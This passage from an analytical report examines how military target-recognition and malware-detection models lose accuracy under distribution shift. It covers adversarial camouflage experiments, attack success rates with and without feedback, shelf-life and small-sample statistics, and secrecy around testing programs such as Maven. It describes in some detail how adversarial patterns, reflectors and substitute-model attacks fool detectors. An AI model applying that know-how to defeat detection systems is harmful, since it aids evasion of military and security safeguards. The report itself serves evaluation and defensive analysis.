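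The inner step finds the most damaging change to each example x, and the outer step adjusts the model's parameters φ to reduce the resulting loss L. The weakness of this method is that it trains the model only against Δ(x), the set of changes the developer allowed for. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against half of the available modifications. Attackers succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half and 91.3% of the time when they could use the full set. A contractor who trains a recognizer on ten paint schemes has evidence about those ten and perhaps some similar ones, but very little about camouflage netting.

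For images, robustness to an adversary and robustness to natural shifts overlap a little. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that making a network resist the most damaging small change to an image provably makes it resist random noise better too. The guarantee doesn't cover natural shifts that this measure of "small" doesn't capture, which probably include a new viewing angle. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that most training methods meant to make models robust gave no protection against the small differences between neighboring video frames, which are one kind of natural shift. A good result in fog therefore can't replace a test against camouflage, or vice versa.

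### Malware detectors tested in time order

Some civilian fields have faced opponents for decades. The Republic of Agora (2023) describes early spam research in which a learning program found words that a filter treated as signs of legitimate mail and used them to get messages through. Card thieves also change their methods once a bank starts blocking them. The best measurements are on malware, because researchers have large public collections of dated samples.

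Researchers often misused those dates. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) describes two common errors. Shuffling apps from different years lets a detector train on malware newer than the apps it is tested on, including close relatives of the test malware. Testing on an unrealistic share of malware also distorts the score, as it did for rocket launchers among ordinary trucks. Kan and colleagues collected 259,230 Android apps, about 10% of them malware, then trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018. They found that removing both errors can lower the measured performance of well-known detectors by up to 50%.

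The area under time (AUT) summarizes a detector's performance as roughly its average score over the test months. A detector that stays at 75% and one that falls steadily from 95% to 55% have the same AUT, though a ministry that retrains often would prefer the second. The original *TESSERACT* (2018) paper therefore suggested also checking the slope of the decline. *EXE-Bench* (2026) reports that most evaluations of Windows malware detectors still ignore change over time.

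The longest public test covers 12 years. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained standard detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for an in-distribution test. The table shows results for the detector that did best on that test, which is based on decision trees.

| | Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
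| F1 | 97.5 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| Share of malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| Share of harmless apps flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

Malware was scarce in some years, which may explain part of the fall in F1, but scarcity doesn't by itself change the share of malware missed. False alarms became rarer while the detector was failing, so an operator who judged it by its false alarms would have thought it was improving. The true miss rate could be higher still, because Haque and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no antivirus program had flagged it.

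Combining several views of an app seems to slow the decay. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) compared detectors that used an app's code, its behavior when running, its internal structure, or combinations of these. The best combination for each test raised one detector's F1 from 91.6 to 92.6 in-distribution and from 35.7 to 47.9 on the most distant years. A test at home could similarly undervalue a second sensor on a military system. But the gains are somewhat inflated, because Kamol and colleagues picked the best combination separately for each test period, which a developer can't do in advance.

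Other detectors have declined more slowly. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of EMBER, a well-known Windows malware detector, fell from 94.8 to 90.5 between mid-2023 and late 2024. *Moirae* (2026) compared detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 with a system of AI agents that had no special training on malware. One older detector's accuracy fell from 92.5% on 2017 apps to 61.5% on 2021 apps, while the agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. However, the agents found only about 77% of the malware from 2021.

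Results like these may overstate how well large models detect future malware, because the models may have read about the malware during training. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) acknowledges this possibility for its detector, which kept performing well for nine months without retraining. On files from another source, the detector still ranked malware above harmless files, but it missed about half of the malware at its old thresholds. Google's mammography system had a similar problem in London, but the result was too many recalls.

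### From a decay rate to a shelf life

In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) found distribution shift in standard datasets for malware and network intrusion. They recommend dividing a dataset into segments to measure how performance changes over time. An evaluator can use the resulting data decay rate to estimate a system's shelf life, the time until it needs complete retraining.

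In the simplest case the score falls by a fixed amount each month:

$$\text{shelf life} = \frac{\text{starting score} - \text{lowest acceptable score}}{\text{points lost per month}}$$

EMBER's F1 fell 4.3 points in about 13 months, or roughly 0.32 a month. If the lowest acceptable F1 were 92, its shelf life would be (94.8 − 92) / 0.32, or about nine months. EMBER's intermediate scores fit a straight line well, but the Android detector's do not. Its miss rate rose by about 20 points a year at first and by fewer than three a year later, and it varied greatly from year to year. An evaluator therefore needs several dated segments to see the shape of the decline, and should not rely on another product's rate.

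Steier and colleagues also suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It can show that the inputs have changed, but not how much accuracy has fallen as a result.

Decay also limits how much data a developer can use. If images are useful for six months and a unit collects 200 a month, the developer will never have more than 1,200 useful images, however long the unit keeps collecting.

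An adaptive enemy makes it harder to predict how long a model will stay accurate. The rate at which accuracy declines on peacetime imagery reflects how quickly vehicles and landscapes changed while nobody had much reason to fool the model. In wartime, accuracy could hold for months and then drop the week the enemy repaints its trucks.

### How far malware resembles vehicles

Malware writers react to the detector, which makes malware a closer comparison than medicine in that respect. Haque and colleagues consider the writers' changing tactics the most significant cause of drift, but they also list Android updates and new habits among honest developers. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, so the rise in missed malware from 1.7% to 50.5% doesn't measure what an opponent can do.

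Software also changes much faster than vehicles. A malware writer can produce a thousand versions of a program in an afternoon and check each one against commercial detectors before releasing it. An army has to send paint and crews to every truck, and it can't shorten a missile to make the launcher look different. Military models will therefore probably lose accuracy more slowly than malware detectors.

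Network defenders also get feedback faster. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, processes about 1.8 million samples a day, according to Kamol and colleagues. A ministry may get only a few dozen confirmed images of a new vehicle variant in a year. A slow decline in performance could therefore do as much harm as a fast one if retraining is even slower. The methods used in the malware tests apply to vehicles much better than the rates of decline found in those tests.

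### The case that attacks are impractical

Many writers on AI security regard military systems as highly exposed. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research center, lists the military among the five areas most immediately affected by attacks on AI. However, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), another RAND study, concluded that such attacks pose less risk than academic research implies. It based this on a hypothetical enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from cameras, radar and receivers that intercept communications.

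They tested the idea in the desert. A drone filmed a Jeep carrying printed patterns that the researchers had designed with full knowledge of the three detectors under test. When they added patterns to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. In the real footage the patterns disrupted the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make them out. Against distant surveillance aircraft, Zhang and colleagues estimate, the enemy would need patterns at least the size of a football field, which no moving vehicle can carry. (One detector often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a pattern, so natural shift was causing trouble too.)

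They add that an attack has to work continuously. If a pattern fooled the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average at 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but neighboring frames show the same paint from nearly the same angle, so the failures would probably cluster and the vehicle might go unseen for much longer.

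A simulation with radar gave a similar result. Reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, and retraining on images with reflectors restored it to 56%. Reflectors also show up brightly on radar, so they may draw attention to vehicles the enemy wants to hide. Combining sensors should make hiding even harder, since a printed pattern doesn't affect radar.

Zhang and colleagues excluded digital attacks because they reasoned that an intruder inside a military network could do worse things than alter images. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly describes ordinary cyberattacks as often more practical than mathematical ones for an attacker with network access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defense the first line of protection against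 many attacks on AI. On this view, a ministry can remove much of the risk without making the model more robust.

### What the enemy has to know

An enemy usually doesn't know which model it faces, but attacks can still work well without that knowledge. In a digital experiment on small everyday photographs, Zhang and colleagues attacked a classifier that was normally 73% accurate. Accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker knew everything about the model, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data and had to build a substitute. However, the substitute learned from photographs very similar to the classifier's. Blurring the substitute's photographs weakened the attack by two points, and an enemy that has never seen the ministry's drone footage would probably do even worse.

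Feedback may help an attacker more than knowledge of the detector's design. McFadden and colleagues' attack program trained on substitute detectors and then attacked the real ones. It succeeded 78.8% of the time when it could try up to 20 times and see each result, but only 43.3% of the time when it had to prepare its disguise in advance. Armies are closer to the second situation. They can see which trucks the drones hit, but they may not know whether a truck survived because of its paint, bad weather or a distracted operator.

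The attacks described so far are calculated from a model, but crude changes require no such calculation. In another RAND experiment, software identified speakers from recordings with 82% accuracy. A sophisticated attack lowered this to 70%, while reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the sophisticated attack was designed to defeat transcription software. Zhang and colleagues treat the success of crude methods as a reason to worry less about calculated attacks. But it also makes distribution shift more worrying, because an enemy can use crude methods without knowing anything about the model.

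### When a countermeasure pays

Cost limits crude methods too. Suppose a truck is worth v, a paint job costs c and lowers the monthly chance of losing the truck by Δp, and the paint works for T months before the other side retrains its model. Painting pays if

$$v \cdot \Delta p \cdot T > c.$$

If the truck costs $100,000, the paint costs $300 and the reduction is two percentage points (all invented figures), T has to exceed 0.15 months, or four to five days, for the paint to be worth buying. Fast retraining therefore makes some countermeasures unprofitable, though it can't stop the enemy from trying them. Zhang and colleagues expect that developing a fix would take days to weeks and that a software update could reach units within hours. They call the time needed to notice the attack "highly variable", because a successful disguise produces no detection for anyone to check.

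Decoys instead cause false detections, which waste missiles or analysts' time. A decoy that fools the software but not the analyst who checks it can still be useful if it occupies enough analysts. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later work, so their reassurance doesn't cover them. MIT SSP's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026) summarizes a newer RAND report that advises the US military to look for ways of using AI that exploit mass and deception, and US opponents could do the same.

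### Striped trucks and welded cages

By June 2026, Russian forces in Ukraine were painting military vehicles with vivid stripes like those on First World War ships, according to *Zebra Trucks* (Chapple, 2026), a Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty report. Experts said the aim was to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", but that any particular paint job would work only briefly. *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila* (Novak, 2026), a Croatian newspaper article, reports that many people doubt the tactic works, because human operators still take part in key decisions.

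The desert trial doesn't settle whether stripes on a truck affect detection. Its patterns failed because the camera was too far away, but an attack drone flies right up to its target, and wide stripes are visible from farther away than a finely printed pattern. Settling the question would require comparing detection rates for striped and plain trucks under the same conditions, and apparently nobody has published such a comparison.

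Crews have changed their vehicles for many other reasons. Both sides have welded metal cages onto tanks to stop explosive drones, and Russian units painted large letters on theirs in 2022, apparently so that their own side would recognize them. The enemy's motive doesn't change the image, so a model may handle a cage as badly as it handles stripes, but the motive does affect how long retraining will help.

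| Change | Main purpose | What the enemy is likely to do after the model learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Confuse recognition software | Switch to another pattern |
| Welded cages | Stop explosive drones | Keep them while drones are a threat |
| Painted letters | Show which side a vehicle is on | Keep them until the marking scheme changes |
| Netting | Hide from people and software | Keep it, because it still works on people |

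An evaluator can treat cages much like a new hospital or a new city, by collecting labeled images and measuring the gap in performance. For stripes, a good score after retraining applies only to the patterns the enemy has used so far, and the improvement gives the enemy a reason to repaint.

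## What a small set of field data can show

A ministry that wants to know how welded cages or a snowy winter affect its detector may have data from only a few sorties (single aircraft flights). Civilian researchers could estimate performance gaps because they had thousands of labeled examples from many domains. Koh and colleagues scored camera-trap models at 48 new cameras, enough to keep one odd camera from distorting the average. A fleet of driverless cars collects similarly varied data just by driving, but Cody, Adams and Beling (2021) point out in *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* that filming for a new military mission can mean flying through hostile airspace under fire.

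*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) uses a military test set of 3,316 labeled frames, but they come from 80 videos recorded at two sites. All the aerial videos come from Fontevraud in France, and all the ground-level ones from near Kongsberg in Norway. If a detector does worse on the aerial images, these data can't show whether the viewpoint or the site is responsible.

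### A perfect score in 30 trials

Suppose a detector finds the vehicle in all 30 trials of a test. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect score in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Independent trials, no failures | Exact limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
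|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If a detector finds the vehicle in all 30 trials, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. One miss in 30 trials would raise that limit to about 15%.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If only six of the 30 trials took place in snow, the exact limit for snow is 39%. The 3/n shortcut gives 50%, so testers should use the exact formula for very small groups. The exact formula also allows other confidence levels, an advantage that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* stresses. At 90% confidence, 0.10 replaces 0.05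 and the limit for 30 trials falls to 7.4%.

### Two thousand images from 20 sorties

Images from one sortie are not independent trials, any more than tissue patches cut from the same slide are. Let m be the number of images per sortie and r the correlation between the results on two images from the same sortie. The variance of the average score is then 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent images. Dividing the total number of images N by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would carry as much information:

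$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

For 2,000 images from 20 sorties, m is 100. If r is 0.3, the factor is 30.7 and the effective sample size is about 65. The table shows how much more images or more sorties would increase the effective sample size.

| Sorties | Images per sortie | Total images | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 65 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 66 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 67 |
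| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 127 |

Spreading the same number of images across twice as many flights nearly doubles the information they provide, while collecting ten times as many images from the same flights adds almost none. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points for 2,000 independent images and 7.3 points for 65.

The same correction applies when a system makes no errors. For 2,000 images without an error, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.15% on the error rate, but with an effective sample size of 65 the limit is roughly 4.5%.

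Testers rarely know r in advance. They can avoid estimating it by calculating one score per sortie and treating the 20 scores as the data. If those scores have a standard deviation of 17 points, the margin of error for the average is about eight points. This method still assumes that the sorties are independent, which is doubtful if they all flew over the same three trucks.

Developers can also thin out related images. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) uses only every tenth frame of one drone dataset because consecutive frames hardly differ.

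### Why more places help more than more pictures

To predict accuracy at a site that nobody has filmed, the tester has to know how much accuracy varies from site to site. Suppose it varies with a standard deviation τ of 10 points. Even with unlimited images at each of D sites, the standard error of the average accuracy is τ/√D, or about seven points for two sites and three for ten. The tester cannot estimate τ from one site, and Liezenga and colleagues' dataset has only one for each viewpoint, despite its thousands of frames.

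How close training images are to the expected conditions can matter more than how varied they are. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used ATRNet-STAR, a collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, and trained each network on 230 images per type, regardless of how many depression angles they covered. Accuracy depended mainly on the distance between the test angle and the nearest training angle, averaging 57% at 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. At 15 degrees, networks trained at one, two or three angles scored almost the same. A developer who knows the likely angle of attack should therefore collect images near it first.

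Shaya also found that adding training images from the test angle for most vehicle types, but not all, reduced accuracy on the rest. When no vehicle type had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When most types had images at the test angle, accuracy on the few without them fell to 9.0%, because the network assigned most of their images to types it had been trained on at that angle. A ministry can easily photograph its own vehicles from overhead, but not the enemy's. If the same effect holds for military vehicles, adding those photographs could make the model more likely to label enemy vehicles as friendly.

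### Reweighting old tests

Importance weighting turned the clear-and-snow detector's 91.5% into 70.5% for a winter campaign. If c_i is 1 when the model gets image i right and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate is

$$\hat a = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{share of image } i\text{'s condition in the field}}{\text{share of that condition in the test}}.$$

With a small test set, the 70.5% is much less certain than it looks. Suppose the test had 100 independent images, 90 clear and 10 snowy. For a campaign with 70% snow, each clear image gets a weight of 1/3 and each snowy one a weight of 7. The effective sample size after weighting is

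$$\frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{500} = 20.$$

The 70.5% estimate now depends mostly on ten snowy images, and its margin of error is about 21 points. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) explains more generally that a larger shift puts more weight on a few examples and makes the estimate noisier.

The method assumes that only the frequency of each condition changes. It fails if, when it snows, crews at the test range parked in the open but crews at the front park under trees. The tester also has to estimate how often each condition occurs in the field. Brown and colleagues suggest asking experts and reviewing intelligence, so an error in the intelligence becomes an error in the accuracy estimate.

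### Borrowing strength from other regions

A hierarchical model treats each region's true accuracy as a draw from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Suppose a small test in region d gives a score y_d with standard error s_d. The model pulls that score toward the average of all regions:

$$\hat a_d = B\,y_d + (1-B)\,\mu, \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_d^2}$$

Suppose a detector averaged 80% in earlier regions, and a few sorties in a new region give 60% with a standard error of 10 points. If regions usually differ by about 5 points, the weight on the new data, B, is 0.2 and the estimate for the new region is 76%. If they usually differ by 15 points, B is about 0.69 and the estimate is 66%.

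So the result depends heavily on τ, which a ministry with data from three or four regions can't estimate well. Civilian studies may be more useful for estimating τ than for estimating the average. The drop at new wheat sites, for example, ranged from 1 to 31 points, which is a reason to doubt a small τ. The model also assumes that the new region is not different in kind from the others. If it is the only one where the enemy covers its vehicles with netting, pulling its score up to 76% hides a real failure.

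### When civilian results drown out military ones

An evaluator can also borrow directly from civilian tests. Suppose a detector was right in 900 of 1,000 civilian trials but only 12 of 20 military ones. A discount α between 0 and 1 sets how much each civilian trial counts:

$$\hat a = \frac{12 + 900\alpha}{20 + 1000\alpha}$$

| Discount α | Civilian trials counted | Estimated military accuracy |
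|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 89.4% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 85.0% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 70.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 60.0% |

With no discount, the military trials lower the civilian figure by less than one point. If the contract requires 80% accuracy, the detector passes at α = 0.1 and fails at α = 0.01. An evaluator should therefore choose α before seeing the military results and also report the results for other values.

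Related images should count as fewer trials even if the civilian and military settings are identical. If the 1,000 civilian trials are images from ten sites, with a correlation of 0.3 within each site, they provide about as much information as 33 independent trials. Counting them as 33 gives an estimate of 79%, just below the requirement.

A different sensor, task or type of vehicle justifies a much heavier discount, and an enemy that has started altering its vehicles may justify ignoring the civilian results altogether. Human judgment of similarity is a poor guide. Cody and colleagues describe a classifier that detected faults in a hydraulic actuator with 98% accuracy, but did only slightly better than guessing after engineers took the same actuator apart and rebuilt it.

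Cody and colleagues summarize the theory in a loose inequality:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \delta + C$$

Here ε_T is the error in the new setting, ε_S is the error in the old one, δ is a measure of the distance between the two settings, and C is a constant that depends on factors such as the model's complexity. As δ grows, a low civilian error guarantees less about the error in the new setting. But measuring δ requires data from the new setting, and the inequality gives only an upper limit on ε_T, so it can't be used to calculate α.

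The military results can show that the civilian evidence was discounted too little. If the detector's true military accuracy were 90%, it would get 12 or fewer of 20 independent trials right only about four times in 10,000, so here the civilian figure is clearly wrong for the military setting. A smaller drop in accuracy would be easy to miss. If the true accuracy were 80%, a 20-trial test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% would detect the difference from 90% only 37% of the time.

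Some defense testers want to combine evidence in this way. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, one of whom is from the Pentagon's operational test office, propose treating simulations, contractor tests and live tests as one "body of evidence". They point to Bayesian methods, the family that includes the discount, and say that testers still need ways to measure how the sources differ. They also suggest that contractors who won't release raw development data could share summaries. Their example is a map of a detector's errors, most of which occurred near the edges of the picture.

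### Simulated flights with real twins

A simulator can produce thousands of flights in weather that the ministry has seen twice. To find out how far to trust them, the tester can recreate each real pass in the simulator and measure the difference in results:

$$\hat a = \bar a_{\text{sim}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{real}_i - \text{twin}_i)$$

Suppose the detector is right in 85% of 5,000 simulated passes. It is also right in 14 of 20 real passes and in 16 of their 20 simulated twins, the same 14 plus two more. The correction is (14 − 16)/20, or −10 percentage points, so the estimate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The real passes alone would give 70% with a margin of 20 points.

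The gain comes from the close match between each real pass and its simulated twin. If the results within each pair were unrelated, the margin would be about 27 points, wider than if the tester ignored the simulator. The correction also has to be the same in the conditions the tester wants to predict. Twenty pairs flown in clear weather show how well the simulator renders a truck in sunlight, but they can't show whether its snow is realistic.

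Van Breugel and colleagues create test data without a physical simulator. They train a generative model on the real test set, use it to produce more examples of a rare subgroup, and score the model under test on those examples. Repeating this with several generators gives a range of estimates. In their experiments, mainly on tabular data such as census records, this method estimated performance on small subgroups more accurately than the real examples alone did. However, if generators trained on the same 20 sorties all leave out blowing dust, their estimates could be close together and still be wrong.

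Each recognizer needs its own check against real data, because models can react differently to simulated images. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), an Air Force Research Laboratory study, used SAMPLE, a dataset of real and simulated radar images of the same ten vehicle types as MSTAR. A network trained only on web images grouped the radar images by whether they were real or simulated, not by vehicle type. After further training on unlabeled radar images, it grouped them largely by type.

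### Web pretraining and military sensors

Foundation models have already learned from millions or billions of images, but they may not offer another way around scarce data. CLIP did poorly on artworks when researchers kept them out of its training data, and infrared and radar images of military vehicles are rare on the web.

Ordinary photographs of military vehicles are common on the web, and web-trained models recognize them well. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested such models on public photographs of 18 vehicle types, including the T-72 and the Leopard 2. The best model reached 88.5% without being trained specifically on those types, though its web training data may have included some of the photographs.

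Training a new final layer on 16 photographs per type raised another model's accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 88.0%. Van Woerden and colleagues report that this made the model less robust to simulated snow. Averaged across all amounts of snow, it kept 36% of its clear-image accuracy, compared with 54% before retraining. Multiplying these shares by the clear-image accuracies gives an average accuracy in snow of about 32% after retraining and about 30% before, so the retrained model was no worse in snow than the original.

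Finding vehicles in field video is harder. Liezenga and colleagues tested detectors on recordings that have never been public, so no web-trained model can have learned from them. The best detector had an average precision of 29.3%. The researchers conclude that training on military images is still crucial, but they did not train a detector on such images for comparison. Small or hidden targets may explain part of the low score, as may bounding boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel.

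The radar evidence is clearer. Inkawhich tested networks on several recognition tasks, first with their features unchanged and then after fine-tuning all their parameters on labeled radar images.

| Accuracy | MSTAR | Trained on simulated radar, tested on real | New ground, 40 civilian types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Largest web-trained network, unchanged | 72.9% | 33.4% | 6.3% |
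| Smaller web-trained network, unchanged | 64.5% | 20.6% | 6.2% |
| Same small network after 110,000 unlabeled radar images | 96.5% | 59.5% | 20.8% |
| Small web-trained network, fine-tuned | 97.7% | 56.5% | 24.3% |
| Small radar-adapted network, fine-tuned | 99.4% | 72.4% | 25.2% |

Fine-tuning on some radar images helped far more than increasing the network's size, even though the largest network has nearly 80 times as many parameters as the small one. Fine-tuning closed most of the gap on MSTAR, where the training and test images are very similar, but on new ground even the radar-adapted network was wrong three times out of four.

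Another version of the network reached 45.2% on new locations without fine-tuning. It had been trained on unlabeled images of the test scenes, probably including most of the test images, so its score does not show how well it would perform in an unfamiliar country.

Shaya's results help explain the difficulty. A network that scored 96.8% on held-out images from its training scenes scored 22.8% on new scenes. Retraining it on images with everything blanked out except the vehicle and a little ground around it raised accuracy on new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of its errors. When Shaya instead removed the vehicle from MSTAR images and left only a thin border of ground, the network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time.

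SARATR-X, a foundation model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 79.2% when given only the border of each image. Both networks scored 99.1% on complete MSTAR images, so the standard test did not reveal SARATR-X's greater reliance on the ground. On new scenes, it scored 16.8%. Shaya warns against ranking the two networks on that result, since their order was reversed on the official benchmark, but neither did well.

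Larger radar collections may help. In *SARVLM*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million pairs of radar images and text, and it outperformed general vision-language models on radar tasks.

Large collections of captioned thermal images are also lacking, according to *T-CLIP* (2026). *ThermEval* (2026) found that vision-language models trained mostly on color images make systematic errors on thermal ones. Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues' *Thermo-VL* (2026) reports strong gains from adding a component trained on thermal images.

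Eker and colleagues measured how different kinds of training data affect a vehicle detector's performance. They trained the detector on three infrared drone datasets, where it had an average precision of 63.3, and tested it on two others. One was similar to the training data, while drones had filmed the other from much lower altitudes. They then added images from the new datasets to the training data.

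| Added training images | Similar dataset | Low-altitude dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Color photographs turned gray | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Photographs turned into synthetic infrared, best version for each | 60.1 | 40.6 |
| Real infrared | 67.5 | 52.3 |

On the similar dataset, gray photographs worked almost as well as synthetic infrared, probably because they already showed the new roads, viewpoints and vehicle sizes. Synthetic infrared helped more at low altitude but recovered only 15 of the 27 points that real images added. A color photograph doesn't show which engines are warm, so the software could only estimate this based on the infrared images it was trained on. One translation program made detection worse than adding no images at all, because it sometimes moved the vehicles but not their labels, which then marked empty road.

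All the vehicles in these infrared tests were civilian, but the low-altitude result is still useful guidance for a ministry with a few sorties. About 1,000 labeled infrared frames from the new setting doubled the detector's score. Those frames came from many video sequences, and a thousand frames of one parked tank would probably help much less.

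## Secrecy, independent checking and defense test rules

A tester with data from 20 sorties has to make choices that can decide whether a detector passes, such as how heavily to discount civilian results. Civilian researchers make similar choices, which outsiders can often check. When a ministry classifies the data, the model and the results, only people inside the government can check the tester's choices. In the United States, the office that oversees much of that checking lost most of its civilian posts in 2025.

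### How outsiders found the civilian failures

Researchers found some of the failures using public data. DeGrave and colleagues could show that COVID-19 detectors relied on image markers without any hospital's permission, because the X-rays were public. Shaya removed the vehicles from radar images in MSTAR, which is also public, and found that their type could often be identified from the ground alone. But MSTAR dates from the 1990s. Only testers with security clearances can run such an experiment on a current system, and they need the developer's images. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's operational test policy for AI-enabled systems, makes program managers responsible for giving testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications.

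Customers with their own records found other failures. The hospital researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model had both its scores and the patients' later diagnoses. A military unit that uses a recognizer every day may also notice its mistakes and can report them to the developer. But it usually can't publish them, so another unit may have to discover the same fault itself.

Published replications showed that some apparent progress was not real. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz retrained competing methods under equal conditions, most of the advantage over standard training disappeared. The military substitute is a second team of government testers who rerun the contractor's evaluation. Under the manual, testers should seek contract terms that give them the necessary datasets, trained parameters and training settings. Without those terms, they can still feed the finished model new images and study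 its outputs. For the Pentagon's operational test office, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues explored methods for testers who know little or nothing about a system's algorithms (*Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, 2023).

Mandatory crash reports started the federal inquiry into Tesla's driver assistance. The nearest military equivalent is an internal investigation into civilian harm, and the public may never see its results. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the US military rejected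 his claim and never released the results of a second review.

The public learned of Maven's part in the attack only in 2026, from Katrina Manson's book. The case shows that outsiders can investigate a strike for years without knowing that a model was involved. It is not evidence of a perception error, because the software correctly detected a vehicle.

### What the public can't learn about Maven

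The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from US federal agencies. Kraus writes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' requests since soon after the 2018 controversy over Google's involvement. A researcher therefore can't use the law to obtain even a redacted test report. The program's budget is also classified, so outsiders can't tell what share of it the Pentagon spends on testing.

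The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms supported also remains classified, according to Shabibi. Without it, outsiders who confirm a few mistaken strikes can't calculate an error rate. A published total for all strikes may not be enough either. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days during the 2026 campaign against Iran, but that figure doesn't show how many began with a model's detection.

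Shabibi tried to work around the gap by comparing civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. Harm increased, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This is weak evidence about the software's accuracy, because harm also rises when commanders order more strikes or accept more risk.

Most of what the public knows about Maven's performance comes from Manson's hundreds of interviews. Kraus considers her account neutral but says her sources may sometimes have given her a curated view.

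### Demonstrations and leaks

Officials publicize successes and unhappy users leak failures, but neither group may be interested in publicizing a careful internal test with mixed results. Maven began with a demonstration. A colleague of its first director paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos, and the model impressed the deputy secretary of defense by putting a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Later successes also reached the public as anecdotes, such as one about an algorithm that detected a person hiding in bushes during a raid. Accounts of failure include one about operators in Somalia who disconnected the software.

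Suppose a program tests its model in ten regions, and accuracy holds up in eight and collapses in two. An official shows a journalist results from one of the eight, and a soldier describes one of the two failures. The public could have heard the same two stories if accuracy had collapsed in eight regions and held up in two. More anecdotes wouldn't help much unless someone also disclosed how many tests were run.

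Medicine has publication bias too, but a reviewer can collect every published study and count the drops in performance, as Yu, Mohajer and Eng did for radiology. A defense ministry could allow a rough count without revealing any vulnerability by reporting each year how many recognizers it tested under new conditions and how many met their requirements.

### When secrecy makes a test better

Secrecy has one clear advantage for testing, apart from making attacks harder. If developers never see the test images, they can't tune a model to them. Tuning doesn't require cheating. A contractor who tries many versions of a detector and keeps the one with the best test score will usually keep one that was partly lucky. If k versions all have the same true accuracy a, and their errors are independent, the best score will be about

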